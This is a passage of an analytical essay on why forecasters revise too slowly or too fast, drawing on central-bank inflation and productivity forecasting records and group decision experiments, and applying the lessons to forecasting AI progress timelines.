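In the financial crisis the Bank did move its forecast away from the target, and the result was worse. In early 2009 it forecast inflation of 0.5% for early 2011, and the outcome was 3.6%. Goodhart and Pradhan still credit the committee with seriously trying to forecast instead of relying on an automatic return to 2%. But a forecaster who drops a fixed assumption in the middle of a crisis may replace it with something less accurate.

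Goodhart and Pradhan found that in calmer years central banks overestimated their ability to bring inflation back to target. They blame an unjustified belief that the public's expectations are well anchored. Financial markets may listen to the central bank, but households and firms seem to judge inflation by their own experience, especially of food and energy prices. Goodhart and Pradhan guess that the forecasts would have been more accurate if central banks had not counted on expectations to help return inflation to target, but they lacked the internal data to test this.

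An AI company could make the same mistake about its own plans. Suppose it intends to finish a set of safeguards before its models can help build a biological weapon. The plan looks sound if the company forecasts that this capability will arrive after the safeguards are finished. Forecasting an earlier arrival would force it to speed up the safeguards or delay the model, so it has a reason to avoid that forecast. A government that has restricted chip exports has a similar reason to forecast slow progress abroad.

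#### Errors that cancel out

Over the whole period that Goodhart and Pradhan studied, the Bank's two-year forecasts averaged 1.94% and inflation averaged about 2.0%. The averages were close partly because errors in crises offset errors in calm years.

Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, looked for this kind of cancellation in the European Central Bank's forecasts from 1999 to 2023. They sorted the forecasts by the inflation rate the bank could see when it made them, and they estimated the dividing line from the data instead of setting it in advance. The resulting line was 1.8%, about where other researchers put the ECB's unofficial target. The bank under-predicted inflation when the rate was above that line, and its forecasts tended to be slightly too high when the rate was below it.

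Inflation was above the line in 58% of quarters. If forecasts were 0.3 points too low in those quarters and 0.4 points too high in the rest, the errors would nearly cancel, and the average would be 0.58 × 0.3 − 0.42 × 0.4, or almost zero. An analyst who checked only the average would conclude that the bank had no bias.

Granziera and colleagues found that mistaken assumptions about oil prices, interest rates and the exchange rate explained some of the forecast errors, but the bias remained after accounting for them. Standard statistical models had the opposite bias and returned inflation to target too slowly. The researchers therefore suggest that the bank may shade its forecasts to steer the public's expectations, though they stress that they have not identified the cause. Goodhart and Pradhan reject deliberate deception, because hundreds of experts in several countries would have had to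 keep the secret. Central banks also use structural models with anchored expectations, which Granziera and colleagues did not test. Those models could produce a quick return to target even if the bank were not trying to steer expectations.

An AI forecaster can run the same check by sorting her past forecasts by how fast AI was progressing when she made them.

### The cost of changing a published number

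A forecaster may also change her mind without changing her forecast. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) studies the US inflation forecasts that about 100 professionals a year gave Bloomberg between 2010 and 2019. In a typical month only 43% changed their forecast, by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. Fewer revised as the end of the year approached, although a new inflation figure came out every month.

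Baley and Turén explain this with a model in which forecasters update their beliefs correctly but pay a price for changing what they publish. Each month, a forecaster's loss is

(f − π)² + r × (f − F)² + κ if she changes her forecast

where f is her published forecast, π is the outcome, F is the average of everyone's forecasts, r measures how much she dislikes standing apart from that average, and κ is a fixed cost of revising.

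This example includes only the pull of the consensus. If she believes inflation will be 3.0%, the consensus is 2.4% and r is 0.5, her best published figure is (3.0 + 0.5 × 2.4) / 1.5, or 2.8%. She has taken in all the news, but a reader of her forecast would conclude that she had not.

The fixed cost explains the long pauses. Suppose κ is 0.12 and ignore the consensus. A gap of g points between her belief and her published number adds g² to her loss in every remaining month. With twelve months left, she revises once the gap exceeds 0.1 points. With three months left, she waits until it exceeds 0.2, because a correction would reduce her loss for fewer months. This simple version leaves out the chance that later news closes the gap without a revision.

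The model also reproduces a pattern that economists usually attribute to bias, in which individuals seem to over-react to their own information and under-react to public information. If Baley and Turén are right, some of the slowness in surveys comes from how forecasters report their forecasts, not from how they think. The evidence that the consensus influences forecasters is indirect, though, since they may move towards the average simply because they have seen the same data. The fixed cost of revising also seems to vary between employers, as consulting companies revised 1.4 times as often as universities.

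Both obstacles to revision probably exist in AI forecasting. In December 2025, for example, Kokotajlo's median was unchanged and lagged behind his own expectation. A Metaculus user can change a forecast in a minute but sees the community's median, much as Bloomberg's forecasters see their consensus. A forecaster who rebuilds a large model must do a lot of work for any revision, however small, and she can reduce that work by publishing a rough correction first, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026.

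### The International Energy Agency's solar forecasts

Technology forecasters have made similar errors, even though they have no inflation target to defend. In the 2009 edition of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would have a little under 250 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2030. The world had about 23 GW at the time and passed the projected level in 2016.

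The projection implied that the world would install about 11 GW a year on average, but it installed about 17 GW in 2010 alone. Later editions started from the new, higher total but mostly kept annual installations roughly flat. By 2016 the world was installing more than 70 GW a year. The agency kept correcting the level of its forecast but left the growth rate almost unchanged, which is the weakness of starting each forecast from the previous one.

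An AI forecaster can repeat this error while appearing to respond to new data. Suppose she assumes that the time horizon doubles every six months, but it actually doubles every four. Each January she replaces her starting value with the latest measurement and projects a fourfold rise over the year. The horizon rises eightfold, so her forecast is half the outcome every year.

The IEA's main defence is that these were not predictions but scenarios of what would happen if governments kept to the policies they had already adopted or announced, and governments then did more. That explains part of the miss. But forecasters can learn from a condition that fails in the same direction year after year, and readers who needed a forecast used the scenario as one.

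Feedback between sales and prices made the error larger. The price of solar panels has historically fallen by about 20% each time total production doubles. Going from 23 to 250 GW takes about 3.4 doublings, which roughly halves the price. That is a fall of a little under 4% a year if spread over 21 years, but about 10% a year over the seven years it actually took. A projection with slow installation therefore also has slow price falls, which give buyers little reason to install faster, so the two assumptions seem to confirm each other.

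### Checking an AI forecast

Many AI timelines come from models with a similar loop. They project AI companies' computing power and research effort, turn these into a rate of progress, and set a level at which the capability arrives, such as a time horizon of a working month. As AI systems take over more of the research, progress adds to the research effort.

A forecaster can look for the step that delays revision as the Bank's staff did. Suppose last year's model predicted a time horizon of 4 hours and the outcome was 12. She reruns the model with the computing power that companies actually had, and it gives 6 hours. The forecast missed by 1.6 doublings, and computing power beyond what she had assumed explains 0.6. The remaining doubling comes from the model or from her adjustments to it.

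She has to be careful about which inputs to treat as outside events. Gas prices do not depend much on British inflation, but the research effort in an AI company increasingly depends on how good its AI is. If she treats a jump in AI's contribution to research as an unforeseeable input, she leaves out of the model's error something the model was supposed to predict.

The same steps as in the Bank's round then give her a short list of things to check:

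| Step | What to check in an AI forecast |
|---|---|
| Model | How much of last year's error remains after a rerun with the true computing power and staff numbers? |
| Starting point | Did the last few updates change the growth rate, or only the current value? |
| Manual adjustments | What do all the adjustments since the last rebuild add up to, and do they mostly go one way? |
| Fixed assumptions | Which quantities does the model hold constant, such as the returns to research, and when did anyone last estimate them? |
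| The organisation's own plans | Would an earlier date mean that a safeguard, budget or policy is too late? |
| Publication | Would the forecaster give a different date in private, and what stops her from publishing it? |
| Agreement | How far apart were the individual forecasts before the group settled on one? |
| Past record | Do the errors change sign between periods of fast and slow progress? |

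## Weighing evidence that official figures do not yet show

Official productivity figures are revised for years, so company reports, equipment orders and profits may show a structural break first. But this evidence covers only part of the economy, and people tend to repeat the most striking examples. *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) uses meeting transcripts to trace two decades of argument among FOMC members about such evidence. Members who cited companies' experience were wrong about productivity in the 1980s and largely right in the 1990s.

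### Company reports in the 1980s

In May 1983, as the US economy recovered from a recession, Fed staff put trend productivity growth at 1% a year, rising to between 1.25% and 1.5% in 1984. Fed chair Paul Volcker called this pessimistic. A year later, Volcker and Boston Fed president Frank Morris pointed out that the boom in equipment spending was almost entirely in electronics, which they took as a good sign for productivity. Morris added in July 1984 that firms expected extraordinary gains from their new equipment, which would explain why they were willing to pay so much to finance it. The staff kept their estimate at 1.25%, which was already twice their figure for the 1970s.

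By 1986 the critics were attacking the data. Wayne Angell, a Fed governor, noted that manufacturing productivity was growing by more than 3% a year, so the low overall figure implied falling productivity in services, which he thought nobody knew how to measure. The staff conceded that their data on services were poor, but in November 1989 their estimate was still 1.25%.

Data available in 2010 put average growth in the 1980s at 1.4%, much closer to the staff's figure than to the 2% or more that many people had hoped for early in the recovery. The staff deserve some credit, but an estimate that hardly moves will look accurate in any decade without a sharp change in the growth trend.

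### Greenspan's case in the 1990s

The staff remembered this success. In August 1992 Alan Greenspan, Volcker's successor, asked whether their 1% estimate might be too low. They replied that people had made the same mistake in the early 1980s, when it was hard to tell a lasting improvement from the usual rebound after a recession.

In December 1992 Greenspan argued that computers had brought few gains while software lagged behind the hardware. Better software, he said, was now letting firms reorganise their work. In 1993 he began to doubt the official figures, which showed productivity falling while employment and hours rose strongly. By December 1995 he was telling the committee that new equipment and software were changing business permanently, and that the improvement was hard to see mainly because "the data are lousy". He called this a hypothesis and said it would take five to ten years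 to be sure.

He relied on more than anecdotes. Pay, prices and profits allow a rough check on productivity that does not use the official estimate of output:

productivity growth ≈ growth in hourly pay − price growth + growth in profit margins

If hourly pay rises by 4%, prices rise by 1.5% and margins stay the same, productivity must have grown by about 2.5%. If margins widened, productivity grew faster. In the mid-1990s, pay and margins were rising while prices stayed under control. In May 1997, Greenspan used the pay data to estimate that productivity had grown by about 3% over the previous year. This calculation is approximate because it leaves out other costs, such as energy and imports.

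Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, two Fed economists, examined the official data at Greenspan's request in 1996 and found no sign that productivity growth had accelerated. The data also implied that productivity in unincorporated service businesses had fallen by about 0.5% a year for two decades, which they thought unlikely.

That finding helped Greenspan less than it seemed to. If statisticians had understated service productivity growth by the same amount for twenty years, true growth had been higher than reported throughout, and nothing had changed in the 1990s. Angell had complained about the same flaw in 1986. To show a break, Greenspan needed evidence that the understatement was growing or that something else had changed.

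AI forecasters can also mistake a corrected measurement for faster progress. Suppose a set of tests understates every model's time horizon by a factor of three. Correcting the error puts the models about 1.6 doublings further along the trend. If the horizon doubles every six months, the forecast date becomes nine or ten months earlier, but the forecaster has no reason to think that progress has sped up.

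### How the staff caught up

The staff forecast missed the acceleration in productivity that began in 1995, and it only started to catch up in 1998. Anderson and Kliesen attribute a large part of the productivity errors to forecasts of GDP growth that were too low, so a mistaken trend estimate was not the only cause. The table shows the staff's estimates of trend productivity growth.

| Meeting | Staff estimate of the trend |
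|---|---|
| November 1989 | 1.25% |
| August 1992 | 1.0% |
| February 1997 | 0.9% |
| May 1997 | 1.2% |
| May 1998 | 1.5% |
| March 1999 | 1.9% |
| June 1999 | 2.25% |
| February 2000 | 3.0% |
| August 2000 | 3.5% |
| December 2001 | 1.5% for 2002 |

In February 1997 the staff cut their estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%, although they thought productivity had grown at an annual rate of 2.5% in the latest quarter. In March 1998 they forecast that productivity would fall at an annual rate of 2.2%, because it had risen above their trend line and they expected it to return. That forecast depended on the trend line being correct.

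Once the official figures rose, the staff raised their estimate further than almost anyone else. It reached 3.5% in August 2000, after revised figures showed productivity growing at 5% to 6%, while outside forecasters' estimates were between 2.3% and 2.7% early the next year. By December 2001 the staff had cut their estimate by more than half. After reacting too slowly while the figures were too low, they had reacted too quickly to unusually high ones.

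### What the corrected data show

The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) compares three versions of the official data for the same years.

| Data available in | Average productivity growth, 1989–1995 |
|---|---|
| September 1996 | 0.89% |
| February 2000 | 1.40% |
| June 2026 | 1.51% |

Much of the first increase came from the 1999 overhaul of the national accounts, when statisticians began counting software spending as investment. Greenspan was therefore right that the figures were too low, but part of what he noticed was an old error in the statistics. The revised figures are mostly for years before the acceleration, so raising them makes the later increase in growth look smaller.

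The stronger evidence for a break comes from a comparison in the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). The first published figures showed annual productivity growth slowing from 3.4% in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4% a year later, but the revised figures show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%. A forecaster relying on the official data in late 1996 would therefore have got the direction of the change wrong.

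Greenspan had already told the committee in March 1993 that productivity was picking up substantially and that he suspected the improvement was "basically real". But on today's figures, productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 was about the same as in the 1980s. Anyone who credits him with spotting the break in 1995 should also count a false alarm in 1993.

### Could anyone have known?

Company reports can't be used to tell the two decades apart, because in both of them firms were buying electronics and expecting large gains. Committee members also complained about the data on services in both decades. Even the argument from profits was old, since Edward Boehne, another Fed official, had raised it in February 1983.

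Timing is a better way to tell a productivity surge from an ordinary recovery. Productivity usually grows quickly just after a recession and slows late in an expansion. Wolman (2026), in *Al Broaddus, Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, points out that other years of fast growth since 1971 followed recessions, while the surge of 1996 to 1999 came late in an expansion. A forecaster who had decided in advance to discount good news from the first years of a recovery would have ignored the enthusiasm of 1983 and Greenspan's remark in 1993, but would still have listened to him in 1996. A similar discount is probably warranted in the months after a major AI release, because people are then testing the new model on whatever it does best.

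In 1996 nobody could have been confident that productivity growth had picked up. The published data suggested otherwise, and the staff had a good record of doubting such claims. Rising pay and profits alongside stable prices were a reason to take a break in the trend seriously, perhaps as a one-in-three possibility, but not to assume it. By February 1998 the evidence was much stronger. Published figures showed that output per hour in nonfinancial companies had risen 3.2% over 1997, a full percentage point more than the year before, and the expansion was almost seven years old. The staff still forecast slower growth for 1998, which is harder to defend than their caution in 1996.

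In 1996 a substantial minority of the committee wanted to raise interest rates because unemployment was falling, but Greenspan persuaded them to stay at 5.25%. He could act without being sure because, if he was wrong and inflation rose, the committee could raise rates later, though the delay would do some harm. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, drifted down through 1997, even as unemployment fell to 4.7%, well below the 5.5% to 6% at which the staff expected price pressure to begin. The committee did not rely entirely on his hypothesis, and raised rates by a quarter of a point in March 1997.

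### Faster growth, higher rates

Al Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, accepted that productivity might be accelerating but drew the opposite conclusion about interest rates. At the May 1997 meeting he argued that households and firms that expect higher incomes will borrow to spend and invest before the economy can produce the extra output, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates have to rise to hold demand back. Marvin Goodfriend, an economist at his bank, and Robert King, a consultant to it, put a number on the claim that year, arguing that if trend growth rises by half a percentage point, real rates must rise by at least as much.

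Greenspan stressed the supply side, where faster productivity growth raises the amount the economy can produce and slows the rise in firms' costs. Strong growth therefore need not mean that the economy is overheating.

Events supported Greenspan and Broaddus at different times. Broaddus voted against the committee's decisions in late 1997 because he wanted tighter policy, and in May 1998 he admitted that the inflation he had predicted had not come. But the staff's simulations suggested that higher productivity growth would hold inflation down only temporarily. By May 1999 Greenspan also thought that demand was growing too fast, and the committee raised rates by 1.75 percentage points in under a year, starting that June.

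Two officials can agree that the pace of AI progress has doubled and still disagree about what to do. One may want to pass a safety rule before the next models arrive, and the other may want to wait because any rule written now will soon be out of date. A committee should record its estimate of the trend separately from its preferred response. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a member misjudged the evidence or only disliked the policy it seemed to imply.

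### The Federal Reserve and AI in 2026

The FOMC now has to make the same kind of judgement about AI. According to Wolman, output per hour in nonfinancial companies rose by 3.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, more than twice its average over the previous 25 years. But *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, a broader measure that also accounts for capital, has been growing at close to its historical average. Workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if the equipment is no better, so heavy investment could explain part of the difference. Fed chair Warsh said on 16 November that productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

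The committee's projections give little sign that members expect a boom. The March and June figures come from The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026). The September interest rate figures come from *美联储FOMC经济预期* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), and the September growth figures come from a second report there with the same title.

| Median projection | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
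|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth in 2026 | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| GDP growth in 2027 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth in 2028 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Fed's interest rate at the end of 2026 | 3.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Members moved their growth forecasts by at most 0.2 points in six months, and their interest rate forecast by 0.7 points. GDP growth also depends on how many people work, so members could have raised their estimate of productivity growth while keeping their GDP forecast steady. The change in the interest rate forecast mostly reflects inflation. The same newspaper's *美联储预测中值* shows that the median member now expects inflation to return to 2% only in 2029, a year later than in June.

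#### Three scenarios and a task force

Warsh has set up five task forces to advise on Fed policy, one of them on productivity and jobs. At its conference in San Francisco on 16 November, he described three outcomes that the Fed's staff had begun to model. In the best, AI raises productivity, workers and investors share the gains, and growth stays well above its long-run average with nearly full employment. In another, growth is also above average, but automation raises unemployment. In the last, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, and the economy slows and later recovers without any productivity gain.

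Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that Warsh called the three scenarios "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said some other outcome would probably prove more accurate. Planning for several outcomes is sensible, but the scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can check later whether the Fed revised them too slowly. The staff could fix this by giving each scenario a probability every quarter, with a fourth probability for "none of these".

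The conference also produced the kind of evidence that Morris and Greenspan used to bring to the committee. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports three examples. The head of the lender Affirm said that AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of new features by 80%. These are the same claim, because someone who works five times as fast needs a fifth of the time. The head of the payments company Stripe said that twice as many new businesses were joining its platform each week as a year earlier. The head of Providence, a large health system, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments were saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day.

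Even if all three statements are accurate, they may add up to little in the national figures. If software engineers do 2% of all work and each becomes five times as productive, the economy saves 1.6% of its working hours. Spread over four years, that adds about 0.4 points to annual productivity growth, well within the normal variation from year to year. The doctors' gain might not appear at all if they use the time they save to go home earlier. A company can gain new customers from its rivals, so Stripe's figure may overstate the number of new businesses in the country.

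The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the task force, expects AI's effect on the economy to disappoint both optimists and pessimists. He argues that regulation and weak competition will slow its spread in health care, education and housing, which are among Americans' biggest expenses. His view and the executives' reports can both be right. But the task force has heard largely from people who run or fund technology companies, and it would learn more from a random sample of firms, including some that tried AI and stopped using it.

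#### Inflation from building data centres

Greenspan's check on productivity is less encouraging today than it was in 1997. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September put growth in private-sector labour costs at 3.3% over the year to June and core inflation at 3.4% over the year to August. Because labour costs and prices are rising at about the same rate, fast productivity growth would have to show up as wider profit margins. That may be happening, since company earnings are strong. The check is unreliable this year, however, because tariffs and expensive imports raise consumer prices without raising what American firms earn on their own output.

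The Fed's staff attribute part of the rise in inflation to AI, because data centres have pushed up the cost of components for consumer electronics. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record. He notes that Warsh's speech did not mention inflation, although many of Warsh's colleagues blame the data-centre boom for it and have signalled support for further rate increases. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson came close to Broaddus's argument when he said that permanently higher productivity growth could make firms want to invest more and so raise interest rates. The committee had already raised rates by a quarter of a point in September, and Warsh afterwards described productivity growth as strong.

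In the model that Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan estimate, firms must train staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Measured productivity falls at first and rises later, while inflation rises at once because firms spend heavily. The early years of a real AI boom would therefore show ordinary productivity figures and high inflation, but so would an expensive disappointment. This makes it hard to tell Warsh's best scenario from his worst using official data. Anyone who explains weak figures this way should say by what year the gains must appear, because otherwise no run of weak figures could count against the explanation.

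In the same model, fighting inflation aggressively barely slowed adoption of the new technology, so the committee may not have to settle the question before it acts. Bank lending fits this result. Since early 2023, lending for investment to industries that supply the AI build-out has grown about 6% more than lending to other borrowers at the same bank, even though those industries' interest rates rose 0.4 percentage points more. But a surge in loan demand would raise both lending and rates, so the pattern does not show how much investment higher rates prevented.

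### Rules for using early evidence

A forecaster should decide what would count as evidence before she hears it. In January she might choose ten software companies and write down that, if at least three report by June that AI agents finish week-long projects unaided, she will raise her probability of a break from 20% to 35%. If fewer do, she will lower it to 15%. These numbers are consistent only if she thinks there is a 25% chance of hearing at least three such reports, since 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%. Committee members who collect anecdotes as they go rarely lower their estimates when such reports don't come, because people tend not to bring up companies where nothing happened.

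She should also ask what she would hear if there had been no break. Suppose she starts from a 10% probability of a break, and firms report large gains from new technology in 90% of periods with a break and 60% of periods without one. Such reports raise the probability only to 14%. Suppose also that rising pay, rising profits and stable prices appear together in 60% of periods with a break and 15% of those without. That combination alone raises the probability from 10% to 31%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, together they raise it to 40%. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible ones the combination of pay, profits and prices is stronger evidence than company reports, because company reports were enthusiastic in the 1980s too.

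Forecasters need a list of past alarms to get better percentages. For the FOMC, the list would include the claims of 1983 and 1984, counted as one, Greenspan's remark in 1993, and his case from 1995 on. Only the last coincided with a break in the trend. One in three is a rough figure from a tiny sample, and Greenspan made two of the three claims, but it is still more useful than remembering only 1995. AI forecasters can build a longer list quickly. Each time someone whose judgement they trust says that a new model has changed everything, they can record the date, the claim and the current trend, then check a year later whether the measured pace of progress has changed.

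## Choosing who revises: individuals, committees or crowds

Alan Blinder and John Morgan, both economists at Princeton, tested Blinder's view that committees are inclined to compromise and inertia, and the results contradicted it. Blinder had formed that view as the Fed's vice chairman. Episodes like the one in 1996, when Greenspan took the productivity acceleration seriously while the Fed's staff still doubted it, can suggest something similar: that committees are to blame for slow revisions and one well-chosen person should decide instead.

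### Groups that steer a simulated economy

Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, asked students to act as a central bank. The students set the interest rate for 20 quarters in a computer-simulated economy with unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. At a random point in the first ten quarters, demand rose or fell permanently, which moved unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Smaller random shocks hit unemployment and inflation every quarter, which made the lasting change hard to spot. The students knew that a change would come within the first ten quarters, but not its timing, direction or size.

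Players could score up to 100 points each quarter and lost one point for every 0.1 by which unemployment or inflation missed its target. They also lost 10 points each time they changed the interest rate, to discourage constant tinkering. Twenty groups of five took part, and each student played 20 games alone and 20 with the group. In half of the group games three members had to agree on the rate, and in the other half all five had to.

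Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how many quarters of data passed between the change in demand and the first move in the interest rate. Groups took 2.30 quarters and individuals 2.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the groups were more accurate, with a first move in the wrong direction in 9.5% of games, against 15.7% for individuals. Requiring unanimity made no significant difference to speed or score, because the last one or two members almost always gave in once the others agreed.

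These students tended to hurry. In 15% of games they moved the interest rate before demand had changed, and Blinder and Morgan believe that players generally decided too soon. The experiment therefore shows that hasty people decide no more slowly in a group than alone. It is weaker evidence about groups of cautious officials, who may make each other more cautious.

Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the game with 252 students at Berkeley, in groups of four or eight. The larger groups scored only about one point more than the smaller ones after allowing for ability. In about half of the groups, the student who had scored best alone served as leader, could break ties and earned double. These groups did no better than the rest.

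In *Committees Versus Individuals*, Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), economists at the Bank of England, ran a similar game with 170 students at the London School of Economics. The students formed 34 committees of five and voted at separate computers, and the program set the interest rate at the median vote. In this game, players lost four points for every 0.1 they missed by, so their scores are not comparable with the American ones.

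| Experiment | Individuals' score | Groups' score | Individuals' lag (quarters) | Groups' lag (quarters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 85.3 | 88.3 | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| Berkeley | 81.1 | 86.6 | about 3.3 | about 3.3 |
| London | 41 | 68 | not reported | not reported |

Part of the gain in London came from using the median vote, which discards the occasional disastrous one. The rest apparently came from members watching how the others voted. Discussion did not raise scores, as committees that could discuss their decisions scored 67 and those that could not scored 69. The weakest players gained the most, and committees beat every member except the best, judging members by how they played alone at the end. An organisation could therefore do as well with one person as with a committee, but only if it could identify the best person in advance.

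One London result does fit committees' reputation for moving gradually. Lombardelli and colleagues compared the players with a near-optimal rule that took the hidden change into account as soon as it happened. 92% of individuals varied interest rates more than this rule would have, compared with only 9% of committees. Some of the committees' restraint was sensible, because they had to infer that the change had happened.

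Theory gives more reason to worry about committees that decide by consensus. In the model in *Too little, too late* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004), these committees change interest rates less often than committees that vote, and when they do, they more often move several steps at once. The Princeton students showed no such effect under the unanimity rule, perhaps because they had little reason to hold out. A committee member who has given speeches defending the old view has more reason to hold out.

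### When people miss a change and when they imagine one

*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) tested individuals on the narrower problem of noticing a change. Players saw red and blue balls drawn one at a time, at first from a mostly red urn. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to a mostly blue urn. The researchers varied the chance of a switch and how much the urns differed, and told the players both.

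The right answer depends heavily on the chance of a switch and the mix of balls in each urn. If the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, and one urn is 90% red and the other 90% blue, a blue ball on the first draw already raises the probability of a switch to 69%. If the chance is 2.5%, and the urns are 60% red and 60% blue, the probability after one blue ball is less than 4%, and it takes seven blue balls in a row to pass 50%.

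In one of the three studies, 50 students bet on the colour of each ball before seeing it. An ideal player would bet on blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the first condition above, where change was common and the signals were clear, players waited until the true probability of a switch averaged 90%. In the second, they changed their bets at only 11%. The 90% slightly exaggerates their slowness, because a single blue ball raises the probability from 20% to about 70%, so even an ideal player would have changed bets well above 50%. Massey and Wu conclude that people respond mainly to the signal they have just seen and too little to the conditions that produced it.

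In another study, 40 students gave the probability of a switch after each ball. They moved too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. When change was common and signals were clear, a blue ball typically justified a rise of 23 points, and they raised their estimate by 12. When change was rare and signals were noisy, it justified 6 points and they moved by 2. The shortfall in points was larger in the first case, as the theory predicts, but the students also made a slightly larger share of the justified move in that case. The betting study provides clearer evidence.

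The form of the question also affected how students revised. Those who gave probabilities mostly under-reacted, while those who placed bets changed their minds 42% more often than an ideal player would have. An AI company may get more false alarms if it asks its staff whether the trend has changed, yes or no, than if it asks for the probability that it has.

#### Which condition AI forecasting resembles

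Todd dates one acceleration in AI progress to 2024, and METR's estimate of November 2026 points to another. Two changes since 2019, when METR's series begins, would mean a 6% chance of a change per quarter. Counting only from 2024 gives 17%, which is too high because that period starts with a known change. Both figures fall within the range that Massey and Wu used. If the changes are real, the pace of AI progress is closer to their unstable conditions than to their stable ones.

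Signals become clearer the longer a forecaster waits. A single model's time horizon is a noisy signal. But two years after the doubling time falls from six months to four, time horizons will be four times as long as the old trend implied, which is hard to explain as noise. Massey and Wu's results therefore suggest that AI forecasters will over-react to individual releases and then be too slow to accept a lasting change. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones.

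The same advice is unlikely to correct both over-reaction and under-reaction. In *Detecting regime shifts*, Kirshner (2023) found that people thinking more abstractly over-reacted less when change was rare and signals were noisy, but under-reacted more when change was common and signals were clear. Reminding forecasters to look at the big picture could therefore help in the week after a model release but worsen under-reaction at the annual review.

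### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Revising in small steps hid a change in the economy from the Bank of England, but good forecasters also tend to make small revisions. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. They worked alone on 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. The average person made one forecast and one revision per question, and moved the probability by 20 percentage points. The researchers grouped people by how often and how far they revised on some questions, then scored them on others using the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible.

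| Typical revisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate, mainly because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but improved as the question went on. Those who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse than others, so returning to a question helped only if forecasters were willing to change their forecast.

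Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger revisions. Shrinking every revision by 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, and enlarging every revision by 20% to 30% made the forecasts 0.3% more accurate. About two-thirds of the participants would have done better with larger revisions. Telling forecasters to make small revisions would therefore be a mistake, even though the best forecasters make them.

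The researchers caution that their result may not apply in fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, where a few decisive results arrive at once. They doubt that calm conditions explain the result, because the tournament covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and the pattern also held on questions where the status quo changed. But forecasters seldom have to abandon a model of the world to answer a question that closes in three months, whereas revising AI timelines can require it.

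#### Why small steps failed the central banks

Small revisions can correct a forecast that started out good. After a structural break, the starting forecast is wrong, and a forecaster who revises it in small steps takes years to catch up.

The interval between revisions matters as much as their size. Suppose the pace of progress has changed, and a forecaster closes 5% of the remaining gap each time she revises. Revising every week, she closes about half of the gap in a quarter and 93% in a year. Revising every quarter, she closes only 19% in a year. But weekly revision works only if she has new evidence each week, and AI forecasters often don't. If her data arrive quarterly, she needs to close more of the gap each time.

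Small revisions can reflect new information or a delayed response to old news. A tournament forecaster who moves from 40% to 43% has usually learned something that day. A committee that raises its forecast by 0.2 points in each of five rounds may be responding to the same news each time, which the test for correlated revisions can detect. A forecaster can also check for this by writing a new forecast without looking at the old one and comparing the two. If they differ by much more than the latest news can explain, she has probably stayed too close to the old number.

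Atanasov and colleagues also discuss a study of experts who adjusted a model's forecasts at work. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, while large ones improved them. One possible reason is that employees, unlike tournament players, have managers to impress and make small changes to look attentive.

### What the experiments leave out

The students in the Princeton, Berkeley and London experiments all knew that a change was coming, so the experiments tested how quickly groups detect one. The FOMC in 1996 had to decide whether there had been a change at all, and a group that starts out doubting this may be much slower.

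The players in Massey and Wu's study had no public forecast or career to protect. Massey and Wu note that people with a stake in the old regime may be slower to recognize that it has ended, and that changing course in business costs money. AI companies have such a stake when adopting a shorter AI timeline would delay a product, and a well-known forecaster may have built a reputation on a long one.

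Each student formed their own idea of how the simulated economy worked, so their errors partly cancelled. Members of a real committee also often rely on the same model. A bank's committee starts from one staff forecast, and AI forecasters read the same METR chart. If the shared source is wrong, the median forecast will be wrong too, however many people contribute.

Finally, Blinder and Morgan measured how quickly groups decided by the amount of data they used, not by the time they took. They are fairly sure that groups took longer by the clock, which did not matter in the game but does matter for AI. A committee that meets every quarter will take up a piece of news about six weeks after it arrives, on average. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 30% in those six weeks.

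### A person, a panel or a platform

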